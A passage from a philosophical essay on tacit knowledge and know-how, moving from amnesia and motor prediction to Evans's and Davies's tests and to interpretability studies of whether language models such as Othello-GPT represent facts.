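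Premise 3 is therefore false if "independent" means that neither system ever contributes to the other's work. A weaker claim still holds, which is that damage can spare much of one kind of learning while severely reducing the other. This is a reason to think that H.M.'s tracing did not depend on a lasting memory of facts about tracing. But the weaker claim concerns one component of some skills, while premise 2 is about know-how in general, including that of a cook who works from a remembered recipe.

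### Brain systems and propositions

Even a perfect separation between declarative and procedural memory might not tell us what kind of state know-how is. Beth, Jon and Kate kept much of their memory for facts without their memory for personal episodes, but nobody concludes that only one of these kinds of memory has content. Similarly, Stanley has argued that declarative and procedural memory could both be propositional, with declarative memory containing propositions about how the world is and procedural memory containing propositions about ways of acting.

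Schwartz and Drayson reply that this shows only that the view is consistent. A second strand of the argument from cognitive science does not depend on separate systems. When cognitive scientists call a representation propositional, they usually mean that its parts combine like the words of a sentence. They attribute such representations to people to explain how people report facts and draw inferences from them. For example, someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France and learns that the president works in the capital can infer that the president works in Paris. Skilled movement does not generally need this kind of explanation, and there are others, such as trained networks and the way a body uses its surroundings. If this argument is right, there is no scientific reason to think that know-how is propositional.

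Whether that refutes Stanley depends on what he means by "propositional". He says his view leaves open how the brain realises knowledge. Stalnaker's view of belief likewise allows that a person could believe something without having anything like a sentence in the brain. Schwartz and Drayson insist that the two sides nevertheless disagree about the same question, whether know-how is a relation to a proposition. The two sides differ over whether the best scientific explanation of a mental state tells us what that state is. Schwartz and Drayson do not answer this and ask only for consistency. They complain that Stanley and Krakauer rely on studies of amnesia when these seem to favour intellectualism, but put arguments about meaning ahead of science when the studies do not.

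This is a fair criticism of Stanley and Krakauer, but the experiments are still relevant to philosophy. They can count against the claim that the swimmer's body follows a stored description of the stroke. It is hard to say, though, what experiment could count against someone who claims only that she has a disposition that deserves the name "knowledge of a proposition".

The second strand also leaves open whether skill has another kind of content. Even if procedural memory holds nothing like sentences, it could hold something like Toribio's mental maps, which can be inaccurate.

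### Knowing and non-knowing awareness

In 1985 the psychologist Endel Tulving came closer to the question of aboutness by pairing each kind of memory with a kind of awareness. Procedural memory goes with "anoetic" (non-knowing) awareness, which is tied to the present situation. Semantic memory goes with "noetic" (knowing) awareness, which lets a person think about things that are not present. Episodic memory goes with a third kind, awareness of an event as part of one's own past. Tulving also thought that the systems were nested, with semantic memory depending on procedural memory and episodic memory on semantic memory.

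The man at home who thinks about Paris has knowing awareness. H.M., tracing in front of the mirror, was aware of the star and his hand, but he had no sense of having learned anything as the tracing got easier. The swimmer, unlike H.M., remembers that she has learned to swim, but on Tulving's scheme that memory is not part of her procedural skill.

The "non-knowing" awareness that goes with procedural memory does not show that such memory is about nothing. Tulving allowed that a creature with only this kind of awareness can register its surroundings, represent them internally and respond to them, though it cannot consider things in their absence. His pairing of memory with awareness therefore supports a difference in what people can do with the two kinds of memory, and it resembles Neumann's view that humans need representations chiefly for what is not present. The pairing is a proposal about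 how to classify memory, and the experiments with H.M. do not by themselves establish it.

### Predicting where the hand will go

Research on movement offers more direct evidence that skills have content. When a woman reaches for a cup, signals from her eyes and muscles take time to reach her brain and affect the movement, so a fast reach would be partly over before she could correct it. Many neuroscientists believe the brain deals with this delay by using a forward model, a mechanism that predicts the movement's result from a copy of the command sent to the muscles. When the signals arrive, the brain compares them with the prediction and uses the difference, called the prediction error, to adjust the model.

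Suppose that the cup is 30 cm away and the woman has just put on a heavy bracelet, which makes every reach fall 3 cm short. Her motor system does not yet allow for the bracelet, so it sends a command that would carry her bare arm 30 cm and predicts that her hand will travel that far. Her hand travels 27 cm, so the prediction error is −3 cm. If her motor system corrects its predictions by half of each error, it now predicts that every reach will fall 1.5 cm short, so its next command is for 31.5 cm.

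| Reach | Command (cm) | Predicted distance (cm) | Actual distance (cm) | Prediction error (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 27 | −3 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 30 | 28.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 32.25 | 30 | 29.25 | −0.75 |

The numbers are invented and real movements are much more complicated, but the example shows why many philosophers think that such states have accuracy conditions. The first prediction was wrong by 3 cm, and its accuracy did not depend on whether the woman reached the cup. If a friend had pushed the cup 3 cm towards her at the last moment, she would have touched it, but the prediction would still have been wrong. If she had worn no bracelet and the friend had pulled the cup away, she would have missed it, but the prediction would have been right.

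Pietro Mazzoni and Krakauer separated the two kinds of error in an experiment published in 2006. Participants moved a cursor towards a target while the computer rotated the cursor's path by 45 degrees. The experimenters then told them to aim 45 degrees the other way to cancel the rotation, and they began to hit the target at once. But as they continued, their movements drifted and they started to miss. Their motor systems seem to have kept correcting for the difference between where they aimed and where the cursor went, even though they were hitting the target and wanted to keep hitting it.

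This makes premise 3 of the original argument, that an ability has no conditions of correctness, harder to defend. As the woman gets used to the bracelet, she mainly gains better predictions. A defender of the premise can reply, as with the chess program, that the predictions inform the ability without being part of it, but then the ability would include little of what she has learned.

Hutto and Myin can still hold that basic minds have no content. They can say that the brain only compares one signal with another, and that it is the neuroscientist who describes the first as a claim about the hand. A thermostat also corrects itself when two quantities differ. It is also unclear whether the model predicts the position of the hand or only the signals that will come from the eyes and muscles, which resembles the problem of what the frog represents when it snaps at a fly. These are serious objections,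 so forward models do not refute the claim that skill lacks content. They still weaken it because, unlike the rings of a tree, the prediction guides what the body does next, and the system itself responds to a mismatch by making a correction.

Even if the predictions do have content, that doesn't establish intellectualism. Pavese has proposed that motor representations supply the practical way of thinking that is supposed to distinguish the swimmer from the beginner at the poolside. Schwartz and Drayson doubt this. On Pavese's view, a practical way of thinking is part of a proposition that the person can grasp. But people pointing at a target adjust their movement when the target shifts, even if they notice neither the shift nor the adjustment. Motor representations also reflect mathematical relations that most people have no concept of, such as the relation between the speed and the size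 of a movement. So the content may belong to part of the swimmer's motor system even if the swimmer herself doesn't think it.

Forward models also bear on whether an ability can be directed at anything while its owner is asleep. After the third reach, the woman's motor system allows for a shortfall of about 2.6 cm. Suppose it keeps this setting overnight, as H.M. kept what he had learned about the mirror. If someone takes off the bracelet while she sleeps, the setting no longer fits her arm, even though she is not perceiving or intending anything. On the view that forward models have content, part of her ability to reach is wrong about her arm before she wakes up.

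## Rules a system follows without representing them

Some systems behave as a rule prescribes without containing a representation of it. They seem to have more than a bare ability, because the rule predicts what they will do, but less than factual knowledge. In *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1978) recalls a chess program's designer complaining about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful to opponents, who could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program contained representations at many levels, but none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

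A chess program can develop a habit of bringing its queen out early by accident, even if none of its rules concerns the timing of queen moves. Suppose the program gives itself a point for every square its pieces can reach. After each side has moved the pawn in front of its king forward two squares, White's queen can reach 4 squares from its starting place. In one move the queen can get to the right-hand edge of the board, where it can reach 13, so the program will tend to bring it out. A programmer who wanted to remove the habit would find no rule about early queen moves to delete. Lowering the value of a reachable square might work, but it would also change how the program uses its bishops and rooks.

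### Instructions in the head

Jerry Fodor thought that inner instructions explain skilled performance. In *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, Fodor (1968) illustrates this with a little man who lives in a person's head and keeps a library. When the person wants to tie her shoes, he takes down the book on tying shoes. He reads the instruction to take the left free end of the shoelace in the left hand and pushes a button marked with the same words. Wheels, cogs and levers then move her hand to the lace. When he reaches the instruction "end", he puts the book back.

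Fodor argues that the instructions provide the explanation, while the little man stands in for whatever faculties apply information about how to tie shoes. Psychologists could not yet describe those faculties, but they can replace the man in stages. In a later version of the story, he telephones a foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces, whose workers search the incoming signals for traces of shoelace or bend the fingers of the left hand. Each worker's job is simpler than the foreman's. If the simplest jobs can be done without reading instructions, the story escapes Ryle's regress. Pavese's comparison of practical thinking with a program relies on the same idea.

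Most people who can tie their shoes could not recite the instructions for doing it. Fodor argues that they know the instructions tacitly. Roughly, if the best simulation of a person's behaviour runs through certain steps, and those steps would answer the question of how to tie a shoe, then the person tacitly knows that answer. Stich and Nichols call Fodor's paper perhaps the earliest philosophical account of this way of explaining abilities. Such explanations became common in the study of language. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, a widely accepted view is that speakers have an inner representation of their grammar and use it to speak and understand.

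However, a simulation can match a person's behaviour without going through the same steps. Dennett mentions two ways to divide 67 by 12, long division and repeatedly subtracting 12 while counting the subtractions. Both give 5 with 7 left over, so only evidence such as reaction times and typical mistakes can show which method a particular person uses. The best simulation therefore has to match the person's inner steps as well as the result, and Fodor needs to establish, among other things, that the person has such steps.

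### Rules built into a mechanism

Fodor's story ends with wheels and levers that carry out an instruction without reading it. Michael Devitt, a philosopher of language, thinks that much more of a skill could work this way. He distinguishes rules that a system represents and applies from rules that it merely embodies, because the way it is built takes it through the steps they describe. In a mechanical adding machine, for example, a peg on the units wheel pushes the tens wheel forward after each full turn. The rule for carrying a 1 describes what happens inside the machine and explains why its sums come out right, but no part of the machine represents the rule. Devitt holds that speakers may embody the rules of their language in the same way, and that fluent speech alone doesn't show that they represent them.

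Dennett has another objection to Fodor's position. In his 1975 book *The Language of Thought*, Fodor proposed that believing something consists in having a formula in an inner code that the mind's computations use in the right way. But people have believed for years that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, although the thought had probably never occurred to most of them. They are unlikely to have stored this as a sentence, or to have worked it out from other stored sentences in an idle moment. Fodor could say that they *would* produce the sentence if asked, but Dennett answers that this makes belief a disposition, the kind of account Fodor rejected. Fodor had joked that for enough money he would stand on his head whenever someone said "chair", but that he still knew what the word meant. This counts against the idea that a belief is one simple disposition to behave, but not against the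 complicated dispositions Ryle had in mind. Dennett points out that a computer program is a very complicated specification of dispositions.

Dennett also imagines two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's inner processes match those of a woman called Mary as closely as anyone likes, while Sally runs an equivalent program that computes everything differently. Sally's delays and slips may differ from Mary's, but attributing Mary's beliefs and desires to Sally predicts her actions just as well. Dennett concludes that Sally believes whatever Mary believes. He accepts that thought requires inner structure, since a brain as uniform as jelly could not support it, but he argues that the structure need not contain a formula for each belief.

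Martin Roth and Robert Cummins extend this kind of argument from rules to content. They argue, against intellectualism, that a capacity can be intelligent without resting on states with propositional content. Cognitive scientists can explain a capacity by showing how its parts are organised to produce the performance, and whether any of those parts have content is a further empirical question. This argument gives good reason not to assume that every intelligent performance involves content. It does not show that any particular capacity lacks content, because that depends on how the capacity works.

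The adding machine and the chess program both follow a rule without representing it. The adding machine carries by moving a peg, so breaking the peg stops the carrying and little else, whereas the chess program has no part responsible for bringing the queen out. The philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies developed a test that makes this difference precise.

### A language of one hundred sentences

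The test answers a problem raised by W. V. Quine. Different sets of rules can fit a speaker's behaviour equally well. Quine asked what could make it true that one set guides her while another merely fits her behaviour, if she represents none of them explicitly.

Evans imagined a language with ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*. Every sentence consists of one name and one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. The name *a* refers to John and *b* to Harry; *F* means "is bald" and *G* means "is happy". So *aF* means that John is bald, and *bF* means that Harry is bald.

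One theory of this language lists the meanings of all 100 sentences. Another has a statement for each of the 20 words and a rule for combining a name with a predicate. Suppose Rosa has 100 separate dispositions, one for each sentence, like someone who has memorised a phrase book. Tom has 20, one for each word, and they combine whenever he hears a sentence. Both understand all 100 sentences perfectly, so no conversation in the language could reveal the difference between them, although their histories could.

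| | Rosa (100 separate dispositions) | Tom (20 that combine) |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons needed to learn the language | 100 | As few as 10 |
| Hears one sentence with a new name and learns what it means | Understands that sentence | Understands that sentence and nine others |
| Loses one disposition through brain damage | Loses one sentence | Loses ten sentences |
| Changes one disposition after a correction | One sentence changes its meaning for her | Ten sentences change their meaning for him |

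Tom can manage with ten lessons if each contains a new name and a new predicate, and if he already knows that the first word names someone and the second describes that person.

Tom and Rosa are both disposed to take sentences with *a* to be about John, since Rosa's 100 dispositions guarantee that she will. To distinguish them, Evans therefore has to mean by a disposition an underlying state that causes understanding. A single state helps to produce Tom's understanding of all ten sentences containing *a*, while ten unconnected states help to produce Rosa's. Davies calls a state like Tom's a "causal common factor".

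This gives tacit knowledge a causal meaning. To say that Tom tacitly knows what *a* refers to is now to make a claim about his inner workings, which could be false even if he never misunderstood a sentence. If an injury took away his understanding of *aF* but left the other 99 sentences intact, that would be evidence against the claim. Quine's question then has an answer, at least for sets of rules that divide up the work differently. The rules that guide a speaker are those that divide it up in the same way as the causes of what she says and understands.

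The adding machine passes this test for the rule about carrying, since the same peg operates in every sum that carries a 1 from the units to the tens. The imagined chess program fails it for the rule about the queen. The points it gives for reachable squares cause its early queen moves, but they cause many other moves too. The designer's remark can be used to predict how the program plays, but it doesn't identify anything in the program that a programmer could change to stop only the early queen moves.

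### Why Davies thought networks fail

In the 1980s many researchers saw trained networks, then usually called connectionist systems, as a way to do without inner rules. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) attributes the standard account to Paul Smolensky. On this account, rules give an idealised description of part of a network's behaviour, but the behaviour does not result from explicit or tacit knowledge of those rules. A rival account posits two systems, or two aspects of one system, one of which does embody what the rules describe.

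Davies considered the matter in a 1990 paper on networks. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know*, sets out his three conditions for tacit knowledge and illustrates them with a small network that completes sentences about tourist sights with either "Paris" or "Berlin":

- **Semantic description.** The network's inputs and outputs have to represent something. A sentence about the Eiffel Tower does.
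- **Causal systematicity.** Where several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one mechanism has to account for all of them. The same component should be at work whether the sentence begins "The Eiffel Tower is located in" or "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to".
- **Syntactic structure.** Inputs with a related meaning have to share some physical property that brings the right mechanism into play. Davies's use of "syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here.

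A network that had memorised each sentence separately would resemble Rosa. It could answer every practice question correctly and still fail the second condition.

Davies argued that networks fail the third condition. In a conventional program, the symbol for coffee is the same wherever it occurs. A network of the kind he had in mind represents a word by a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with the context. The patterns for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" are somewhat different and may have no single feature in common. Without a shared feature, nothing ensures that both phrases engage the same mechanism, so the network fails the second condition too.

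A weakness of this argument is that it puts such a network in the same class as a look-up table, which, like Rosa, stores every answer separately. Unlike a look-up table, a network that has learned well can handle new sentences. A test for tacit knowledge should probably distinguish the two.

### Budding's case for transformers

Budding argues that transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, can meet all three conditions if we relax the third. Language models easily meet the first because the words they take in and produce refer to things by convention.

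For the third, she points to the embedding layer, which turns each word into a long list of numbers. Words with similar meanings get similar lists, so we can think of them as close together in a space with many dimensions. Davies required related inputs to have an identical property, but Budding thinks closeness is enough, because it also leads the network to process them in the same way.

Budding may concede more than she has to. The first layer of a transformer gives a word the same list of numbers wherever it occurs, and later layers adjust the list to the context. Sentences that contain the words "Eiffel Tower" therefore start with the same numbers for those words, which is the kind of shared element Davies demanded. She needs the weaker condition only for the later layers and for sentences that describe the tower without naming it.

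The weaker condition also has a drawback. Closeness comes in degrees, and two sentences can be close even though they need different answers. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The replica of the Eiffel Tower is in" share nearly all their words. Closeness makes a network likely to process related inputs in the same way, but it does not ensure that the network processes unrelated inputs differently.

Everything therefore depends on the second condition, and only looking inside a network can settle whether it is met. Budding cites an experiment in which researchers edited one model's association for a landmark and its answers to reworded prompts mostly changed too, as they would if they all depended on a single component. She calls this evidence preliminary, since some edits failed to spread to rewordings or affected unrelated answers, and later work cast doubt on whether the method finds where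 a model stores a fact. It is still the right kind of evidence, similar to the discovery that Tom lost ten sentences through a single injury.

### Whether the test shows content

Budding follows Davies in allowing a network to pass the test for tacit knowledge even if the common factor has no meaning that anyone could state. She also sets aside whether tacit knowledge should be called "knowledge", noting that someone who knows the capital of France has a concept of France and of what a capital is.

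Even a simple device can pass the test. An old hotel has a board of lamps at the front desk. When a guest in any of the ten rooms on the second floor presses a bell, a current goes to a switch that lights the lamp marked "Floor 2". The bell and the lamp have meanings, since the staff use them to learn who wants service and where. All ten bells send the same current to the same switch, so the switch is a causal common factor. An electrician who connected the switch to the lamp marked "Floor 3" would change the board's response for these ten rooms and no others. The board therefore passes the test for the rule that those rooms are on the second floor, but hardly anyone would say that it knows this, even tacitly.

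Passing therefore shows that there is structure, but not that the structure has content. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project*, says that the statements of a theory like the one that fits Tom can be understood either as things Tom implicitly believes or, as Wright finds in Evans, as descriptions of Tom's dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean. Tom's belief that *aF* means that John is bald has content on either view, but on Evans's view the disposition that corresponds to *a* does not need content of its own.

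Evans denied that such dispositions are beliefs, because a belief can serve many purposes. The man's belief about Paris, for example, can help him win a quiz or lose one. Tom uses his state for *a* only to understand sentences, and the hotel switch is even more limited.

If a network used the same component to answer questions, draw conclusions and plan journeys, that would be stronger evidence that the component had content than if the network used it only to complete one kind of sentence. Dennett would agree, since he holds that an inner state represents something because of its function within the whole system. Hutto and Myin would still object that no amount of useful structure makes a state capable of being wrong.

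The result also matters for the swimmer. When intellectualists say that she tacitly knows how she keeps afloat, they may mean only that a single inner state causes many of her movements. If a coach corrected her breathing in one exercise and it improved in all the others, that would be evidence of such a state. But someone who believes that an ability is neither correct nor incorrect can accept this finding. To show that the swimmer knows a proposition, the intellectualist has to show that the state has content as well as effects.

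### Tacit knowledge among the people who write

Sociologists of science use "tacit knowledge" differently, to mean the unwritten understanding that people acquire by spending time with experts. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, argue that this understanding lies with people and that language models depend on what people have written. They draw on a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained why they ignored a fringe paper. The physicists relied largely on tacit knowledge, which they had built up mostly by talking within closed groups of specialists. Language models do not take part in such conversations, so Collins and Thorne consider the models unreliable about science that is still taking shape.

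This does not conflict with Budding's argument. A network might have causal common factors even if it got all of them from human writers, just as Tom's 20 dispositions are his own although he got them from a teacher. Collins and Thorne go further and conclude that the intelligence is in the humans and not in the models.

Collins and Thorne's main example is based on the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door that has no prize behind it, and the contestant then does better to switch to the remaining door. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a deliberately silly variant, but about a year later language models were solving it. They think this happened because people had written about the variant in the meantime or had corrected the models by hand, not because the models reasoned better. When they invented a new variant, a panel of people and a panel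 of models gave starkly different answers. Collins and Thorne expect the models to catch up in the same way.

They also describe "overshadowing", in which an answer is so common in what people have written that models repeat it even when a small change to the question has made it nonsense. This is a real weakness, and Budding's relaxed condition would lead us to expect it, since the altered question is very close to the original. But it concerns how a model sorts its inputs, and a network with Tom's kind of structure could still sort some of them wrongly.

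The explanation of the later successes is harder to assess. Collins and Thorne predict that models will eventually solve the new variant, and they have already attributed that success to human writing, so the success alone could not be evidence against their explanation. A fairer test would be to keep all discussion of a puzzle out of a model's training data and then check whether the model can solve it. Their explanation also works less well for problems that a model solved before any person had written down a solution.

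## When a trained network represents a fact

Even the hotel's board of lamps passes Davies's test for tacit knowledge. To find out whether a network represents the fact that Paris is the capital of France, or is merely disposed to produce the right word, we need a test for content itself. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that theories which explain content in terms acceptable to natural science have converged on two main conditions, information and use. Such theories also have to explain how a state can be mistaken. That makes three conditions:

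- The state carries information about something, because that thing reliably causes it.
- The system uses this information, so changing the state changes what the system does in an intelligible way.
- The state can be wrong.

Tree rings meet only the first condition. The current that reaches the hotel switch carries the information that someone on the second floor has rung, and the board uses it to light a lamp. The current can also be wrong. If damp wiring sends a current when nobody has pressed a bell, the porter climbs the stairs for nothing, and we call it a false alarm because the hotel installed the board to show when guests ring. So the current has very simple content, which comes from people's purposes, but knowing something requires much more than having content.

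Millière and Buckner show how to test a language model for the three conditions, using grammar as an example. A model should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", not "is", so it has to register that the subject is plural. Researchers record the network's inner activity while it processes many such sentences. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the activity alone whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activity carries that information. The researchers then remove only the information about number from the activity. If the network now continues the sentence with "is", it had been using that information.

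Researchers test for error by looking at sentences where the network produced the wrong verb form. Suppose the subject was singular but the probe reads "plural". If changing the network's activity so that the probe reads "singular" also corrects the verb, the mistake probably came from a state that misrepresented the subject's number. But this test assumes that the state's function is to register that number, which a theory of content has to justify.

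### Theories behind the conditions

Under the philosopher Fred Dretske's 1981 definition, a signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so is 1, given the signal and what the receiver already knows. Information defined this way is never false. If flies usually trigger a state in a frog's brain but bees sometimes do too, the state carries only the information that a fly or a bee is present, which is true each time.

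Dretske later added that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He discussed bacteria containing tiny magnets, which in the northern hemisphere pull them down, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. A bar magnet held above the water can lead them up to the surface, where they die. Their internal magnets then seem to misrepresent where the safe water is, but they misrepresent nothing if their function is only to indicate the direction of the surrounding magnetic field.

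Ruth Millikan settles such cases by looking at whatever uses the state. The swimming mechanism helped the bacterium's ancestors survive only when the magnet pointed towards safe water, so on her theory the magnet represents the direction of safe water. The frog's state represents food for the same reason. Hutto and Myin doubt that a history of selection picks out one content. If it does, the theory can apply to networks too, because training favours connections that lead to right outputs, which is a kind of selection.

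Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) also covers states that work like maps. Relations between parts of a map correspond to relations between places. Correspondences are easy to find, since anyone can pair the coins in a purse with the stations on a railway line. Shea therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence, meaning that its success depends on it. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus are active only when the rat is in a particular place. These cells amount to a map if the rat uses the relations between them to find its way.

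### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe tests only whether a network's activity encodes certain information. The researchers choose the labels, train the probe and read the result, and the network may never use what they find. Wu (2026) points out in *Map Users and Mapmakers* that a successful probe is evidence about what the activity encodes, but does not by itself establish that the network's own processing relies on it.

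The information may also have been easy to extract from the input before the network processed it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough picture of geography. A probe that reads the positions of cities off a language model may therefore be finding something that was already in the text. They say that a network has learned a "world model", an inner structure that mirrors the parts and relations of some domain, only if an equally simple function could not have read it off the input.

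They also deny that perfect performance is enough, since a look-up table could predict every position in noughts and crosses without having a model of the game in any helpful sense.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

The best-known attempt to test for more than information uses the board game Othello. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

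Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 "words", such as C4. They did not tell the network the rules, show it the board, or even tell it that C4 is next to C5. It still learned to continue new games with legal moves. To check that it had not memorised the games, they removed every game that opened with C5, about a quarter of the possible games, and trained the network again. Its top choice was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

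So far, this shows only an ability. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the next finding to discovering that whoever has been calling out legal moves in your game has also arranged two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches your board. You would naturally conclude that they use the seeds to keep track of the game.

To look for something like the seeds, Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to read from the network's activity whether the square was black, white or empty. They then adjusted the activity until the probe read a disc as the other colour, and checked whether the network's predictions fitted the altered board or the real one. Suppose, for example, that it is Black's turn, C3 is black, D3 is white and E3 is empty. Black may play E3, because this traps the disc on D3. If D3 were changed to black, there would be nothing to trap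 in that row, and Black could not play E3 unless another line made it legal.

| Step | Result | Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a legal move in new games | 0.01% illegal | 93.29% for an untrained network | The ability |
| Read the board with probes | 1.7% of squares wrong | 26.2% for an untrained network | Information |
| Change one square in the network's activity | 0.12 errors per position, judged by the altered board | 2.68 without the change | Use |
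| Do the same with boards that no legal game can reach | 0.06 errors per position | 2.59 without the change | Use, beyond anything in training |

The impossible boards matter because they cannot have appeared in the network's training data, yet its predictions fit them just as well. A look-up table of past games would have no entries for them.

These probes were small networks. Simpler, linear probes, which only add up weighted activity, were wrong about at least 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found out why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and its activity distinguishes the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, rather than black from white. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were right about up to 99.6% of squares. They could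 then alter the network's representation of the board just by adding a fixed pattern to the activity in each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors per position. The earlier failure suggests that a probe may do poorly because of the researchers' labels, even when the network has the information.

None of these experiments shows by itself that the inner board can be wrong. After an intervention, the inner board differs from the board that the moves produced, but calling this an error assumes that its function is to match that board. There is a good case that it is, on Millikan's and Shea's theories. Training favoured connections that led to legal moves, and these connections probably worked because they kept the inner board matching the game. A more direct test would be to collect the network's rare illegal moves and check whether the inner board was wrong in those cases, and whether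 correcting it made the move legal.

### What later work on Othello found

The basic result has held up. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game. With the full set of random games, all seven chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time, though they erred in about 3% to 6% of cases when they had to produce two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard also matched the inner states of different models with up to 99% accuracy, which they consider much stronger evidence for an inner board than the original probes. This agreement suggests that the game imposes the same structure on different networks, but it doesn't show that the networks use the information they contain.

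In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) repeated the interventions in networks that had learned both ordinary Othello and a second game, such as a variant in which a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. Probes trained on ordinary Othello could alter the network's representation of the board in the second game almost as well as probes trained on that game. In another test, the second game was Othello with the names of the squares scrambled. The network's patterns for the two versions looked unrelated until Chawla and colleagues rotated one set to fit the other, after which their similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random patterns. The structure therefore doesn't depend on how the squares are named, as we would expect if it corresponds to the board.

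*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the main reason for doubt. Vafa and colleagues randomly assigned each board a label of 0 or 1, briefly trained an Othello network on a few examples, and looked at how it labelled other games. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. A network that relies on the board should give such sequences the same label, and should often give different boards different labels. They found that the network tended instead to rely on the set of legal next moves, so it tended to give the same label to different boards that allowed the same moves.

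The interventions are hard to reconcile with the idea that the network represents only which moves are legal, since changing a single square changes the moves in just the way the rules require. The two findings may concern different stages of the network's computation. A network trained to produce legal moves could compute the board first and then use it to compute the moves, and brief retraining could draw mostly on the moves because they are closest to the output. If so, the network represents the board but does not readily use it for a new purpose.

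The network also has other ways to find moves. Nanda and colleagues expected it to compute the board in earlier layers than the moves. But from about the thirtieth move, it often computed the legal moves first, perhaps because almost every empty square is legal near the end of a game. Altering the inner board still changed its predictions at that stage. Millière and Buckner cite further work suggesting that the network computes the board with many local and sometimes conflicting rules. This makes the inner board less like a single coherent model of the game, but it can still be about the board, just as a person who works out what day it is from several rough clues still has a belief about the day.

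Wu points out a different limit to the Othello result, which the computer scientist Andrew Ng took as evidence that language models understand the world to some extent. A system that can use one map may be unable to make another. Wu imagines two systems with the same map of six places and the same method of finding routes, so they answer every question about those places alike. Both then receive reports about which of the fifteen possible connections exist among six other places, but only one can turn the reports into a new map. Questions about the first map could not have revealed this difference. Similarly, Othello-GPT's use of an inner board is no evidence that it could work out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

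*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the Othello evidence for both information and use, with the qualification about "mine" and "yours". It adds some evidence of limited planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, which represents a goal ahead of time and uses it to shape the words leading up to it. But ordinary language is a much harder case than Othello, because researchers cannot write down the state of the whole world and compare it with the network's activity.

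### Editing the city of the Eiffel Tower

The inner board exists only while the network is processing a game, but the man's belief about Paris lasts while he is asleep. A closer counterpart to his belief would be something that stays in the network when it is idle. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a network would encode lasting beliefs in its weights (the strengths of its connections) and current judgments in its activity.

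In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues tried to find and change single facts in a language model's weights. They prompted the model for facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in, and added noise to its activity for the name until it no longer answered "Seattle". Then they restored the activity piece by piece. Restoring the activity in certain middle layers at the last word of the name often brought the answer back. This tests which activity the model uses to produce the answer.

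They then changed the weights in one such layer to alter a fact, for example making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In tests on a large set of invented facts, the edits made the new answer more probable than the old one for about 96% of prompts that reworded the one used for the edit. For prompts about similar, unedited subjects, the true answer was more probable than the new one about 75% of the time, compared with 78% before the edits. Budding relies on results of this kind.

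Later work weakened both halves of the result. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layers picked out by restoring activity were not especially good places to make an edit, so a successful edit does not show where the model stores the fact. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues found that editing methods often failed to change related answers that should follow from the edit. For example, a model edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should also say that it is in Italy and that a visitor to Paris cannot walk to it.

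In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues showed that earlier tests had hidden many failures by feeding the model the correct words of the answer one by one as it responded. When the model had to answer on its own, as it does in ordinary use, the success rate of edits fell from about 96% to about 38%.

Researchers can change many of a network's answers about one subject by slightly changing its weights, but they have not shown that this replaces one belief with another. Someone who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would be surprised to see it on a map of Paris. The edited state often has a narrower use than a belief like that, closer to Tom's knowledge of what *a* refers to than to the man's knowledge of Paris.

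### The reversal curse

Another experiment suggests that a network's ability to recall a fact can depend on the order of the words it was trained on. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained language models on invented statements, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*." The models learned to complete the statement but could not answer the question "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" One version of GPT-3 supplied the right name for 96.7% of descriptions when the training sentences put the description first, but almost never when they put the name first. With the name first, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

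The same thing happened with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time.

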